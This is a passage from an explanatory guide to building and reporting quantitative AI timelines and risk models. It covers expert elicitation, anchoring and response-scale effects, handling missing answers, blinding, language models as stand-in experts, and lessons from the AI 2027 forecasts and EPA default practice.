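The shape of each important distribution needs its own row and provenance class in the inventory. The auditor then reruns the model with two other shapes that fit the same elicited answers, reruns it again with correlated inputs, and reports the spread of results.

If the inputs came from a survey, the auditor can preserve their correlations most easily by sampling each respondent's answers together, as in Bates's check. Otherwise, the auditor can try a moderate positive correlation and a moderate negative one. For example, optimists about AI progress may give both a small compute requirement and a fast growth rate, which would make the two inputs negatively correlated.

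This example uses the model T = G/g from the section on sensitivity analysis, where T is the arrival time, G is the gap in effective compute, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Every version below has the same medians and 90% intervals for G and g, and a median arrival time of 10 years.

| Shape and correlation | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, independent | 10% | 0.14% |
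| Triangular on a log scale, independent | 10% | 0.0004% |
| Log-uniform, independent | 13% | 0% |
| Lognormal, correlation of +0.5 | 6% | 0.01% |
| Lognormal, correlation of −0.5 | 13% | 0.5% |

The five-year result is fairly stable, and a modeller could report it as about 10%, with a range of 6% to 13% across the versions tested. The two-year result ranges from 0% to 0.5% even though every version uses the same expert answers, so a reported figure of 0.14% would reflect the choice of a lognormal curve.

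## Eliciting estimates so that gaps stay visible

The checks so far can identify an unsupported number but not supply a replacement. If nobody has measured the quantity, the modeller has to ask experts to estimate it. The wording of the question can then act as a new default, and the software may still fill in whatever the experts leave blank. The following procedure guards against both problems.

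1. Rank the inputs by influence and weakness of support, as in the section on sensitivity analysis, and ask about those at the top.
2. Define each quantity so that someone could later check the answer.
3. Start with blank fields, not preset sliders or suggested values.
4. Accept "no estimate" as an answer, and ask for the reason.
5. Collect everyone's written answers before any discussion, and before anyone sees the model's result.
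6. Store each person's answer, reasons and date, and keep the old answer if the person changes it.
7. Keep a blank as a blank in the code. If the model needs a number to run, enter a stand-in with a flag that stays attached to it all the way to the headline output.

### Choosing and defining the questions

Even a small model can take a lot of expert time. For one of their nine cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues needed values for ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. At five minutes per guess, the two rounds take more than eight hours. Careful forecasts can take far longer. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

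To save time, Murray and colleagues did not ask about any factor that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. The shortcut is reasonable because AI could raise such a factor by at most 18%. Three of them together, however, could still raise the result by 63%. The inventory should list the skipped values as carried over from the baseline, not as elicited.

Experts can also help choose the questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views about AI risk. They then rated each question by its value of information for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction.

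An invented example shows why such a rating is useful. A forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. A safety test has a 20% chance of going badly, which would raise the forecast to 30%, while a good result would lower it to 5%. On average, the test moves the forecast by 8 percentage points. A dramatic warning sign would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 2% chance of appearing, so it moves the forecast by an average of 2 points. It is therefore better to ask about the test, even though its result would be less dramatic.

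Once the modeller has chosen a quantity, they have to define it so that it can be read only one way. "How likely are defenders to contain a breach?" could mean many things. A better version is "Of break-ins at companies with over 1,000 staff next year, what share will the company stop within 72 hours, before any data leaves its network?" Someone could check the answer against incident reports.

Even "best guess" is ambiguous when a distribution is skewed. In the earlier example of an expert who expects between 1 and 100 attacks a year, the lognormal curve has its peak at 1.4, its median at 10 and its mean at about 27. An expert could reasonably call any of these the best guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) asks for the peak, the single most likely value. This works if the modeller also treats the answer as the peak when fitting the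 curve.

Repeated steps cause a similar problem. An attacker may have to move from one computer to another several times, and Murray and colleagues ask for one probability for all the moves together. If each of three moves has an 80% chance of success, the right answer is 51%, but an expert who thinks of a single move will say 80%. The team acknowledges that combining the moves makes the question harder and may lower the quality of the answers.

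### Why the fields should start blank

A number that people see before they answer tends to pull their answers towards it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

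Experience helps only a little. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents visited a house and read an information pack in which the researchers had altered the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. Their valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for students. An asking price carries some information about a house, unlike a number on a wheel. A preset slider may seem informative too, because users can assume the modeller had a reason for the setting.

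In the stolen-model example from the first section, the last step has a placeholder of 0.5, and the defenders would have said 0.1 if asked. Suppose the form shows them a slider preset to 0.5, and this pulls their answer 40% of the way towards the preset. They enter 0.26, and the headline becomes 5.2% instead of 2%. The inventory would then class the value as elicited, even though the placeholder had raised it from 0.1.

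Experts sometimes need to see a number before they answer. Murray and colleagues had to show the baseline because they asked how much AI would change an existing risk. They warn that experts who review a finished baseline model may stay too close to it, and suggest that several experts could build their own models instead, though this would take more resources. A less demanding option is to ask for an answer first, then show the baseline, let the expert revise, and store both answers. The comparison can also expose misunderstandings. One of the team's experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

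### How the response scale changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public for comparison with the XPT. The 912 college graduates in its sample first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

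| Median estimate | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A modeller who used the public's answer as an input could get almost any headline result by choosing the form of the question. The follow-up changed the scale and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the scale, because people usually see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for elections. Another reader suspected the examples and proposed testing the two effects separately, by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

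Both forms influence the answers people give. For people who answer in whole percentages, the lowest nonzero answer is 1%, which is 150,000 times the median from the follow-up survey.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a reader replied that it leaves open how much smaller the effect would be. The median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance and the median expert 3%. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' figure a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters would be at about 1 in 260,000 and the experts at about 1 in 330,000, so the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

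Scales can also be too coarse. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that response scales with more distinctions improve forecasts of geopolitical events. On a slider that allows only whole percentages, someone who thinks a step has a 0.38% chance of happening has to choose 0% or 1%. If the model multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen, choosing 0% makes the final estimate zero, and choosing 1% makes it about 2.6 times as high as it should be.

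A blank text field avoids this problem. The form can then show the answer as both a percentage and odds, such as "0.4%, or 1 in 250", and ask the expert to confirm it. For rare events, the modeller can give half the experts a percentage form and half an odds form. If the two groups' answers differ widely, the modeller should run the model with each set.

### Keeping a missing answer missing

Experts often have good reasons not to answer. If the form requires a number, they may type 50% to get to the next page, and nobody can later tell that answer from a real judgment that the chances are even. Identical answers raise the same doubt. One of Murray and colleagues' experts gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability on one factor, which could have been a considered view or a sign of fatigue, and a follow-up question would settle which it was.

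This invented log records four replies about the last step of the stolen-model example, the chance that the defenders fail to contain the breach.

| Expert | Answer | 90% range | Reason | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.15 | Most targets isolate infected machines automatically | 3 March |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | Many alarms go unread at night | 4 March |
| C | No estimate | | Depends on whether the target is a bank or a hospital | 4 March |
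| D | No reply | | | |

The two answers average 0.125. The other three steps multiply to 0.2, so the headline estimate is 2.5%. If the software entered 0.5 for C and D, the average would be 0.31 and the headline 6.3%. Setting both missing answers to 0 and then to 1 gives a headline range of 1.3% to 11.3%.

C's refusal is more useful than a forced guess, because it suggests splitting the question into one about banks and one about hospitals. D's silence gives no information about breaches, but it affects how well the panel represents the field. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In the XPT, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suspected that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments for high risk. The log should therefore record how many people the team asked as well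 as how many answered.

The code has to preserve these gaps too. In Python, NumPy's ordinary mean function returns "not a number" if an answer is missing, which alerts the modeller. The pandas library skips missing values by default, so when it multiplies a column of probabilities, a missing step has the same effect as a probability of 1. The safest design stops the run at a missing value until someone enters a stand-in by hand, with a name, a date and a flag. The same rule applies to formulas that fill missing rows in a conditional probability table.

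### What SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method supply

Three established protocols cover most of the procedure. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed one of them, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which centres on a workshop. The experts read a shared file of evidence and privately write down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. A facilitator then reveals the answers for discussion, and the group agrees on a single distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

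Murray and colleagues used IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their first answers and revise them privately, and the analyst combines the revised answers.

Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. If an expert gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 6 to 20 with 60% confidence, the usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of 4.7 to 23.3. The rule is used for convenience, and Murray and colleagues fitted curves to the answers instead.

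The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, tests experts with "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, and those whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight in the final average. On ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the truth about once. The chance of such an expert missing four or more is only 1.3%, so an expert who missed that often would get little weight or none.

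| | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discussion of answers | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Test of accuracy | No | Optional | Yes |
| Final result | One agreed distribution | Combined second-round answers | Average weighted by test scores |
| What the result can hide | Disagreement | Disagreement | Experts with little or no weight |
| Typical time per expert | A day or two for a handful of quantities | Several hours or more, spread over weeks | Half a day to a day, including ten or more seed questions |

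The times are rough and depend mainly on the number of questions. Murray and colleagues describe their process as taking weeks or months. None of the three protocols specifies what the model's code does with a blank, so the modeller has to decide that. A team using any of the protocols should keep the individual answers, because the combined result hides them.

SHELF's single distribution is poorly suited to questions on which people disagree strongly and persistently. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion in the XPT, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The specialists' median for AI-caused extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The average of the two, 1.7%, represents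 neither group well. Running the model once with each group's answers keeps the disagreement visible.

The XPT's format may have contributed to this stalemate. Participants mostly exchanged written comments, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time only the notes remained to explain the original forecast. A live workshop soon after the first round, as in SHELF and IDEA, may work better, though written reasons are useful either way.

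Cooke's method adds questions with known answers, which are worth asking when experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Experts differed in this way in Murray and colleagues' study, which tested whether they gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. But the whole group could be wrong, and only questions with known answers can show that.

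Seed questions for AI could cover next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of attacks in a forthcoming report. It is less clear whether accuracy on such questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophes decades away. The XPT collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 partly to test this, so the full answer will take decades.

### Hiding the result from the person who sets the inputs

Blinding hides the headline result until the inputs are final, so the modeller cannot adjust them, even unconsciously, to get a date that seems sensible. Some readers suspected Cotra of making such adjustments. The simplest way to blind the modeller is to have one person enter the values and another run the model. If someone changes a value after seeing the result, the log should include both values and the reason.

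The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, has used blinding in two ways. In one, Lifland estimated how hard each doubling of the time horizon would be without seeing what the answers implied for the curve. Lifland expected doublings to become noticeably easier somewhere between weeks-long and months-long tasks, because a four-month project needs much more planning and error correction than a one-month project.

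These answers conflicted with the model's curve. Lifland tried other formulas, found no comparably simple one that fitted better, and kept the curve. The blinding was still useful because it gave Lifland a reason to doubt the team's equation, and Lifland published that reason. Giving answers that fitted the curve would have been much easier with the curve in view.

The team also tried not to look at results while setting the parameters for its August 2026 update. It disclosed the one exception, Lifland's uplift parameters, so readers can treat those values with more caution.

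Hiding the output gives less protection when the model is easy to calculate mentally. The simple uplift model has only three inputs, so an experienced forecaster can guess the date without running it. Kokotajlo says he did not do the arithmetic in his head, but blinding is still more convincing for a model with dozens of interacting parameters.

Blinding also affects how much weight to give the agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods of dating the automated coder, which he said had reached their answers "independently". He has a point. He guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates, so deliberate tuning is unlikely. But his sense of how fast AI is moving can influence every guess, including the horizon, uplift and revenue that an automated coder would require. The three methods also use the same model, with the same growth in computing power.

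A calculation with invented figures shows how much a shared error matters. Suppose each method's date has an error of its own and an error common to all three, both with a standard deviation of 12 months. Each method's total error then has a standard deviation of 17 months. Averaging the three methods reduces this only to 14 months, because the common error remains. If the methods had the same total error but shared none of it, the average would have a standard deviation of 10 months. Close agreement suggests that the separate errors are small but gives no information about the common one.

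Kokotajlo also compared the result with the AI 2027 scenario. He judged that real progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. This check relies more on observed events, though the 75% figure depends on which measures the team includes. The comparison moved his date only one month earlier. A stronger test would take the inputs for each of the three methods from a different forecaster and check whether the dates still agreed.

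### Language models as stand-in experts

Language models can answer thousands of questions that no panel of experts has time to answer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues used them because few people know both AI and a particular area of risk. The cyberattack models published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025 show how this can affect a result. Their values came from several sources.

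| Values | Who or what supplied them |
|---|---|
| Risk without AI, all nine models | Published data and case studies, with an expert reviewing each model |
| AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies | Nine human experts, and a language model for comparison |
| AI's effect in the other eight models | A language model, with one human expert checking for implausible values |

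The language model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two such estimates are each 70% lower than the humans', their product is about 11 times smaller. This helps explain why the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

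The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That could be real agreement, but all five were descriptions given to one language model, so they were not independent sources. The language model also sometimes predicted a smaller increase in risk from a more capable AI than from a less capable one, although its instructions said that the more capable AI could also do all the easier tasks. The humans' estimates of total risk rose steadily with capability. Murray and colleagues note that the humans saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged this pattern.

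These differences affect the findings. Murray and colleagues report that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the team also found that the language model often produced narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline range was wide and skewed.

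This can lower an average even if the central estimate stays the same. In the example of yearly attacks, replacing the 90% range of 1 to 100 with one of 5 to 15 lowers the mean from about 27 to 10, so AI would appear to prevent more than 60% of attacks. At least part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the language model fills in a range.

The report states that humans estimated AI's effect in only one model, but readers who skim it may not notice. The abstract mentions both human and simulated experts without giving the split, and the caption of the chart comparing all nine scenarios does not say who supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues do advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

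An inventory needs a separate "simulated" class for values generated by a language model, with the language model's name and version, the prompt, the date and the name of any human reviewer. A value should stay in that class after review, because checking that a number is plausible is easier than estimating it. The comparison with human experts applies only to the version the team tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. A newer language model might come closer to the experts or differ from them in other ways.

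The prompt should also let the language model decline to answer. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) asks for a percentage but accepts "No forecast given" if the language model thinks it cannot forecast the question. Without such an option, a simulated expert is likely to fill every field, including those a human would have left blank.

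A team with little expert time could combine estimates from human experts and a language model. In the ransomware comparison, the language model did well on probabilities and badly on quantities, so the team could ask the experts only for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack. At five levels of AI capability, that is 15 estimates per round instead of 50. The language model could supply the probabilities, labelled as model estimates, and the experts could check a few of them in each new scenario.

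## Reporting a result that rests on defaults

Labels on a model's inputs help only if the people quoting its result see them. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for superhuman AI. They had mistaken the preset forecast on the AI Futures Model's website, aifuturesmodel.com, for his view. The preset, which the site showed to every visitor, used Lifland's median parameters.

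The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post among the papers that made this mistake, even though an explanation in the top left of the page named Lifland as the source of the parameters. The team then changed the preset to Kokotajlo's parameters because the press was writing about him. Printing the forecaster's name right next to the date would guard against the mistake with any preset.

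The error kept spreading after the correction. Nine months later, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, not seven. It had since become much earlier. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

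### Four dates from one forecast

The newspapers also compared two different statistics. The 2027 in AI 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The new date on the website came from a model run with the parameters set to their medians.

A hypothetical model shows how far apart such figures can be. In it, two independent routes lead to the same capability, which arrives as soon as either succeeds. The time each route takes is lognormally distributed, with a median of 10 years and a 90% interval of about 4 to 24 years.

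| Statistic | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The most likely arrival time | 6.2 years |
| Median | The time by which arrival has a 50% chance | 7.5 years |
| Median-parameter run | The output with every parameter at its median | 10 years |
| All-things-considered forecast | The author's own median, after adjusting for what the model leaves out | 8.5 years, if the author adds one year |

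The median-parameter run gives 10 years because both routes take 10 years at those parameter values. In the simulation, one route is often faster than the other, which lowers the median. Someone who compared last year's mode with this year's median-parameter run would report a delay of almost four years, even if neither the model nor its inputs had changed.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent this confusion by adding a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025, which said that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. But they admit that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare medians with medians, or modes with modes, would have had to search for the figures.

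### A graph that the model did not produce

The AI 2027 website also had a graph of time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, shared a version of it as "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo posted a version with a new data point and wrote that the data seemed consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to tell.

titotal found that the timelines model had not produced this curve. The caption gave a 15% reduction for each doubling, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Lifland then plotted real simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them well.

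The forecasters later discovered that the curve did not match its caption either. Their code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. They had planned to replace the curve with a real run but ran out of time before publication, so the graph was a placeholder, like an unexamined number in a spreadsheet.

In their defence, they pointed out that the illustrative curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new data would have seemed to support the model more strongly if they had plotted such a run. That seems right, but they worked it out only after sharing the graph. Readers had been judging the forecast by how well the data fitted a curve that was not part of the forecast. A caption such as "illustration, not model output" would have prevented this.

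### What to publish with the headline

These mistakes, together with the checks in earlier sections, suggest six things to publish with any headline output.

1. The name of the statistic, and of the person whose parameters produced it.
2. A table of every parameter, with a column for its provenance class.
3. The range of headlines that results from varying every unelicited value.
4. A sentence that names the number most able to change the conclusion, and the value at which the conclusion changes.
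5. The model's output and the author's own forecast on separate lines, with the reason for any difference.
6. A log that separates changes due to new evidence from changes due to modelling.

The fifth item matters because authors often disagree with their own models, and not always in the same direction. In January 2026, Lifland's date for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. Lifland's date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every task was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy. A reader who saw only the model's dates would think Lifland expected a much slower takeoff than Lifland did.

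Lifland's history of forecasts shows why the log has to be written at the time. The AI Futures Project published this history in January 2026, with Lifland's reasons for each change. The last column classifies those reasons.

| Date | Median for AGI | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than expected on two benchmarks | Evidence |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably faster progress than expected | Unclear |
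| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Unclear |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high RE-Bench scores | Both |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the AI 2027 timelines model | Modelling |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down | Both |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | Modelling |

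Between April and November 2025 the median shifted later by four years in two steps, and modelling contributed to both. Most of that shift did not reflect news about AI. Two earlier changes together moved the median by 15 years, and within about two years Lifland could no longer say for certain what had caused them.

The team's later updates are better documented. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues published a numbered list of reasons for their earlier dates, but one entry mixes the two types. They shortened the doubling time partly because of new measurements and partly because they had analysed the old data further. Splitting that entry and giving each part's effect in months would let readers see how much of the change came from new measurements.

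### A specimen

This invented model forecasts when ordinary companies will use AI for software projects that take a person about a year. It multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed, adds a delay for adoption, and counts the total from January 2027.

| Parameter | Value | 80% range | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon | 16 hours | 15 to 17 hours | Measured |
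| Required time horizon | 2,048 hours | 512 to 8,192 hours | Elicited from six engineers |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 3 to 5.3 months | Fitted to two years of data |
| Doubling difficulty growth factor | 1 | None | Inherited from a model that gives no reason for it |
| Delay before adoption | 12 months | None | Placeholder |

Going from 16 to 2,048 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 months. Adding the delay gives 40 months, which is almost the same as the simulation's median.

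| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline output | April 2030 (median of the simulation, with the lead modeller's parameters). The 80% interval is mid-2029 to mid-2031. |
| Unelicited values varied | The median moves from September 2028 (growth factor 0.9, no delay) to February 2033 (growth factor 1.1, three-year delay). |
| What would change the conclusion | Adoption before 2030 has a 33% chance. It becomes more likely than not if the delay is under about eight months. Nobody has estimated the delay. |
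| Author's own forecast | Early 2031, because the model leaves out possible chip shortages. |
| Changes since the last version | Evidence: new data cut the doubling time from five months to four, which moved the median 7 months earlier. Modelling: the old code added the delay twice, and fixing this moved it 12 months earlier. |

The 80% interval is two years wide, but changing the two unsupported values can move the median by more than four years, which a reader could not tell from the first entry alone. The last entry matters just as much to someone following the forecast over time. The median moved 19 months earlier, and only seven of those months reflect developments in AI.

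The third entry gives the team its next job, which is to find out whether companies will take more or less than eight months.

### How American regulators handle defaults

Chemical regulators have dealt with missing numbers for decades. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) defines a default as the option that seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". The council recommended that agencies write such choices into guidelines so that assessments would be consistent and companies could anticipate the government's decisions.

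In *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994), a later National Academies committee reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used defaults. The committee supported their use but found that the EPA did not clearly identify them or fully explain their basis. It recommended that the agency name every default and give both the scientific and the policy reasons for it. It also warned that, without shared guidelines, assessors might choose their assumptions according to whether regulating a substance was politically feasible. In a similar way, AI forecasters might adjust a timelines model until the date looks sensible.

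A result can still be uncertain after data replace a default. The EPA had estimated the cancer risk from methylene chloride, a solvent, by scaling up results from animals according to body surface area. Research on how the body breaks the chemical down led the agency to cut its estimate about ninefold. But neither the agency nor the original researchers had considered the uncertainty in the new calculation's parameters. At least one later analysis suggested that a cautious regulator should have raised the estimate instead. A modeller who replaces a placeholder should give the new value a range before reporting a new main result.

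The 1994 committee also warned of "missing defaults", assumptions that an agency uses without stating them. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) gives two examples that apply to AI. One is treating two variables as independent because nobody knows how they are related, which sets their correlation at exactly zero. Kwa's timelines model does this. The other is leaving out chemicals that nobody has studied properly, which gives them no weight in the decision. An AI risk model does the same when it adds up only the scenarios that someone has modelled, since this counts every other scenario as zero.

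The council asked the EPA to calculate the effect on the risk estimate whenever it departs from a default. It also warned that if an agency drops its defaults and reports the full range of plausible assumptions, the range could be too wide to help anyone choose between options. The specimen above has the same problem, since a forecast of 2028 to 2033 is little use to a planner. That is a reason to print the headline and the wide range together and to name the number that accounts for most of the width.

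Regulatory defaults have two advantages over the placeholders in AI models. The EPA mostly chooses defaults that are more likely to overestimate a risk than to underestimate it, so readers know which way an error probably goes. A placeholder of 0.5 could be wrong in either direction. The agency also sets its general defaults before it assesses a particular chemical, which makes them hard to adjust to suit the result. In November 2025 it published online another set of defaults, which it uses for new chemicals when it lacks specific data. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), they cover details such as how much of a chemical stays in equipment before cleaning.

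AI risk modellers could compile a similar list, and they may need one soon. Touzet and colleagues suggest a system in which developers model the risks of their own AI, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. A developer that could choose its own defaults might then bring its risk estimate below the threshold without making anything safer. The regulator should therefore fix the defaults first, and require evidence from any developer that wants to use a lower value.

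### Sensitivity auditing

The statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check in 2013, called sensitivity auditing, for models that influence policy. Besides testing the inputs, the auditor examines why someone built the model, what they assumed without saying so, and how people use the result. Sensitivity auditing has seven rules, which in plain terms ask the auditor to:

- check whether anyone is using the mathematics to impress people instead of informing them
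- look for unstated assumptions
- check whether the modellers made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is
- find the sensitive assumptions before publication, so that critics don't find them first
- make the model open to outsiders
- check that the model answers the right question
- run a thorough sensitivity analysis.

Several of these rules would have helped with AI 2027. The first covers the illustrative graph, and the fourth covers the interpolation bug, which a backcast would have exposed. The team followed the fifth by publishing its code.

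The rule about the right question is the easiest to neglect. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AI by 2030 needs the probability that it arrives before 2030, which is 33% in the specimen. The median arrival date, April 2030, is a poor substitute because the same median is compatible with a probability of 10% or 45%, depending on how spread out the distribution is.

Sensitivity auditing has no scoring system, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model. It works best as a list of questions that the modellers answer in writing.

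### The dispute over publishing guesses

Some critics doubt that better labels are enough. titotal doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but opposes "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and promoting them to a mass audience. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. titotal argues that a casual reader who sees the graphs, appendices and code will assume that strong evidence supports the dates, and that some people have made major life decisions on that basis.

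To show how little the evidence settles, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The superhuman coder arrives within a year on one curve, in about ten years on another, and never on a third. titotal endorsed none of them and declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that precise dates would only make people overconfident. Instead, titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

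The forecasters replied that people have to rely on some forecast. A student who starts law school is betting that lawyers will still have work in several years, even if the student has never thought about AI. The forecasters therefore preferred a flawed model to intuition alone. They compared their work to military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the course of a war.

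Their best argument is that explicit numbers can be corrected. They offered payment for criticism and gave $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, whose objections led to later dates. They also checked their own predictions, which would be impossible with a vague statement that AI is coming soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They disclosed that the 65% figure depended on how they averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

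But the corrections reached a different audience from the original forecast. Critics who read the code got answers and a revised model, while Voss was still repeating the 2034 error in October 2026. Publishing a model invites correction from specialists, but a mass audience may see only the first date and a garbled version of the second. This supports titotal's complaint about promotion more than the one about modelling. A team that expects wide coverage should state its uncertainty in the headline, because the coverage will leave out the appendix.

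A commentator who works on AI governance accepted titotal's technical criticisms but not the conclusion, arguing that far more people are ignoring AI than overreacting to it, and that carrying on as before is also a bet. The commentator found mostly modest examples of people acting on short timelines, such as saving less or delaying having children. The commentator also argued that governance may have no plan that suits every timeline, because someone who expects AGI within a few years should seek influence now, while someone who expects it in 30 should spend years building expertise. By the time a rigorous model exists, it could be too late to act.

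The commentator also conceded that a false alarm could damage the credibility of people in governance, perhaps more than a late reaction would. How to weigh a false alarm against a late reaction depends on rough probabilities, such as whether the chance of AGI within five years is 5% or 40%. A model built on guesses can help distinguish between those figures, provided that varying its unelicited values does not produce a range that includes both. A nine-month shift in the model's median cannot justify choosing one career over another.
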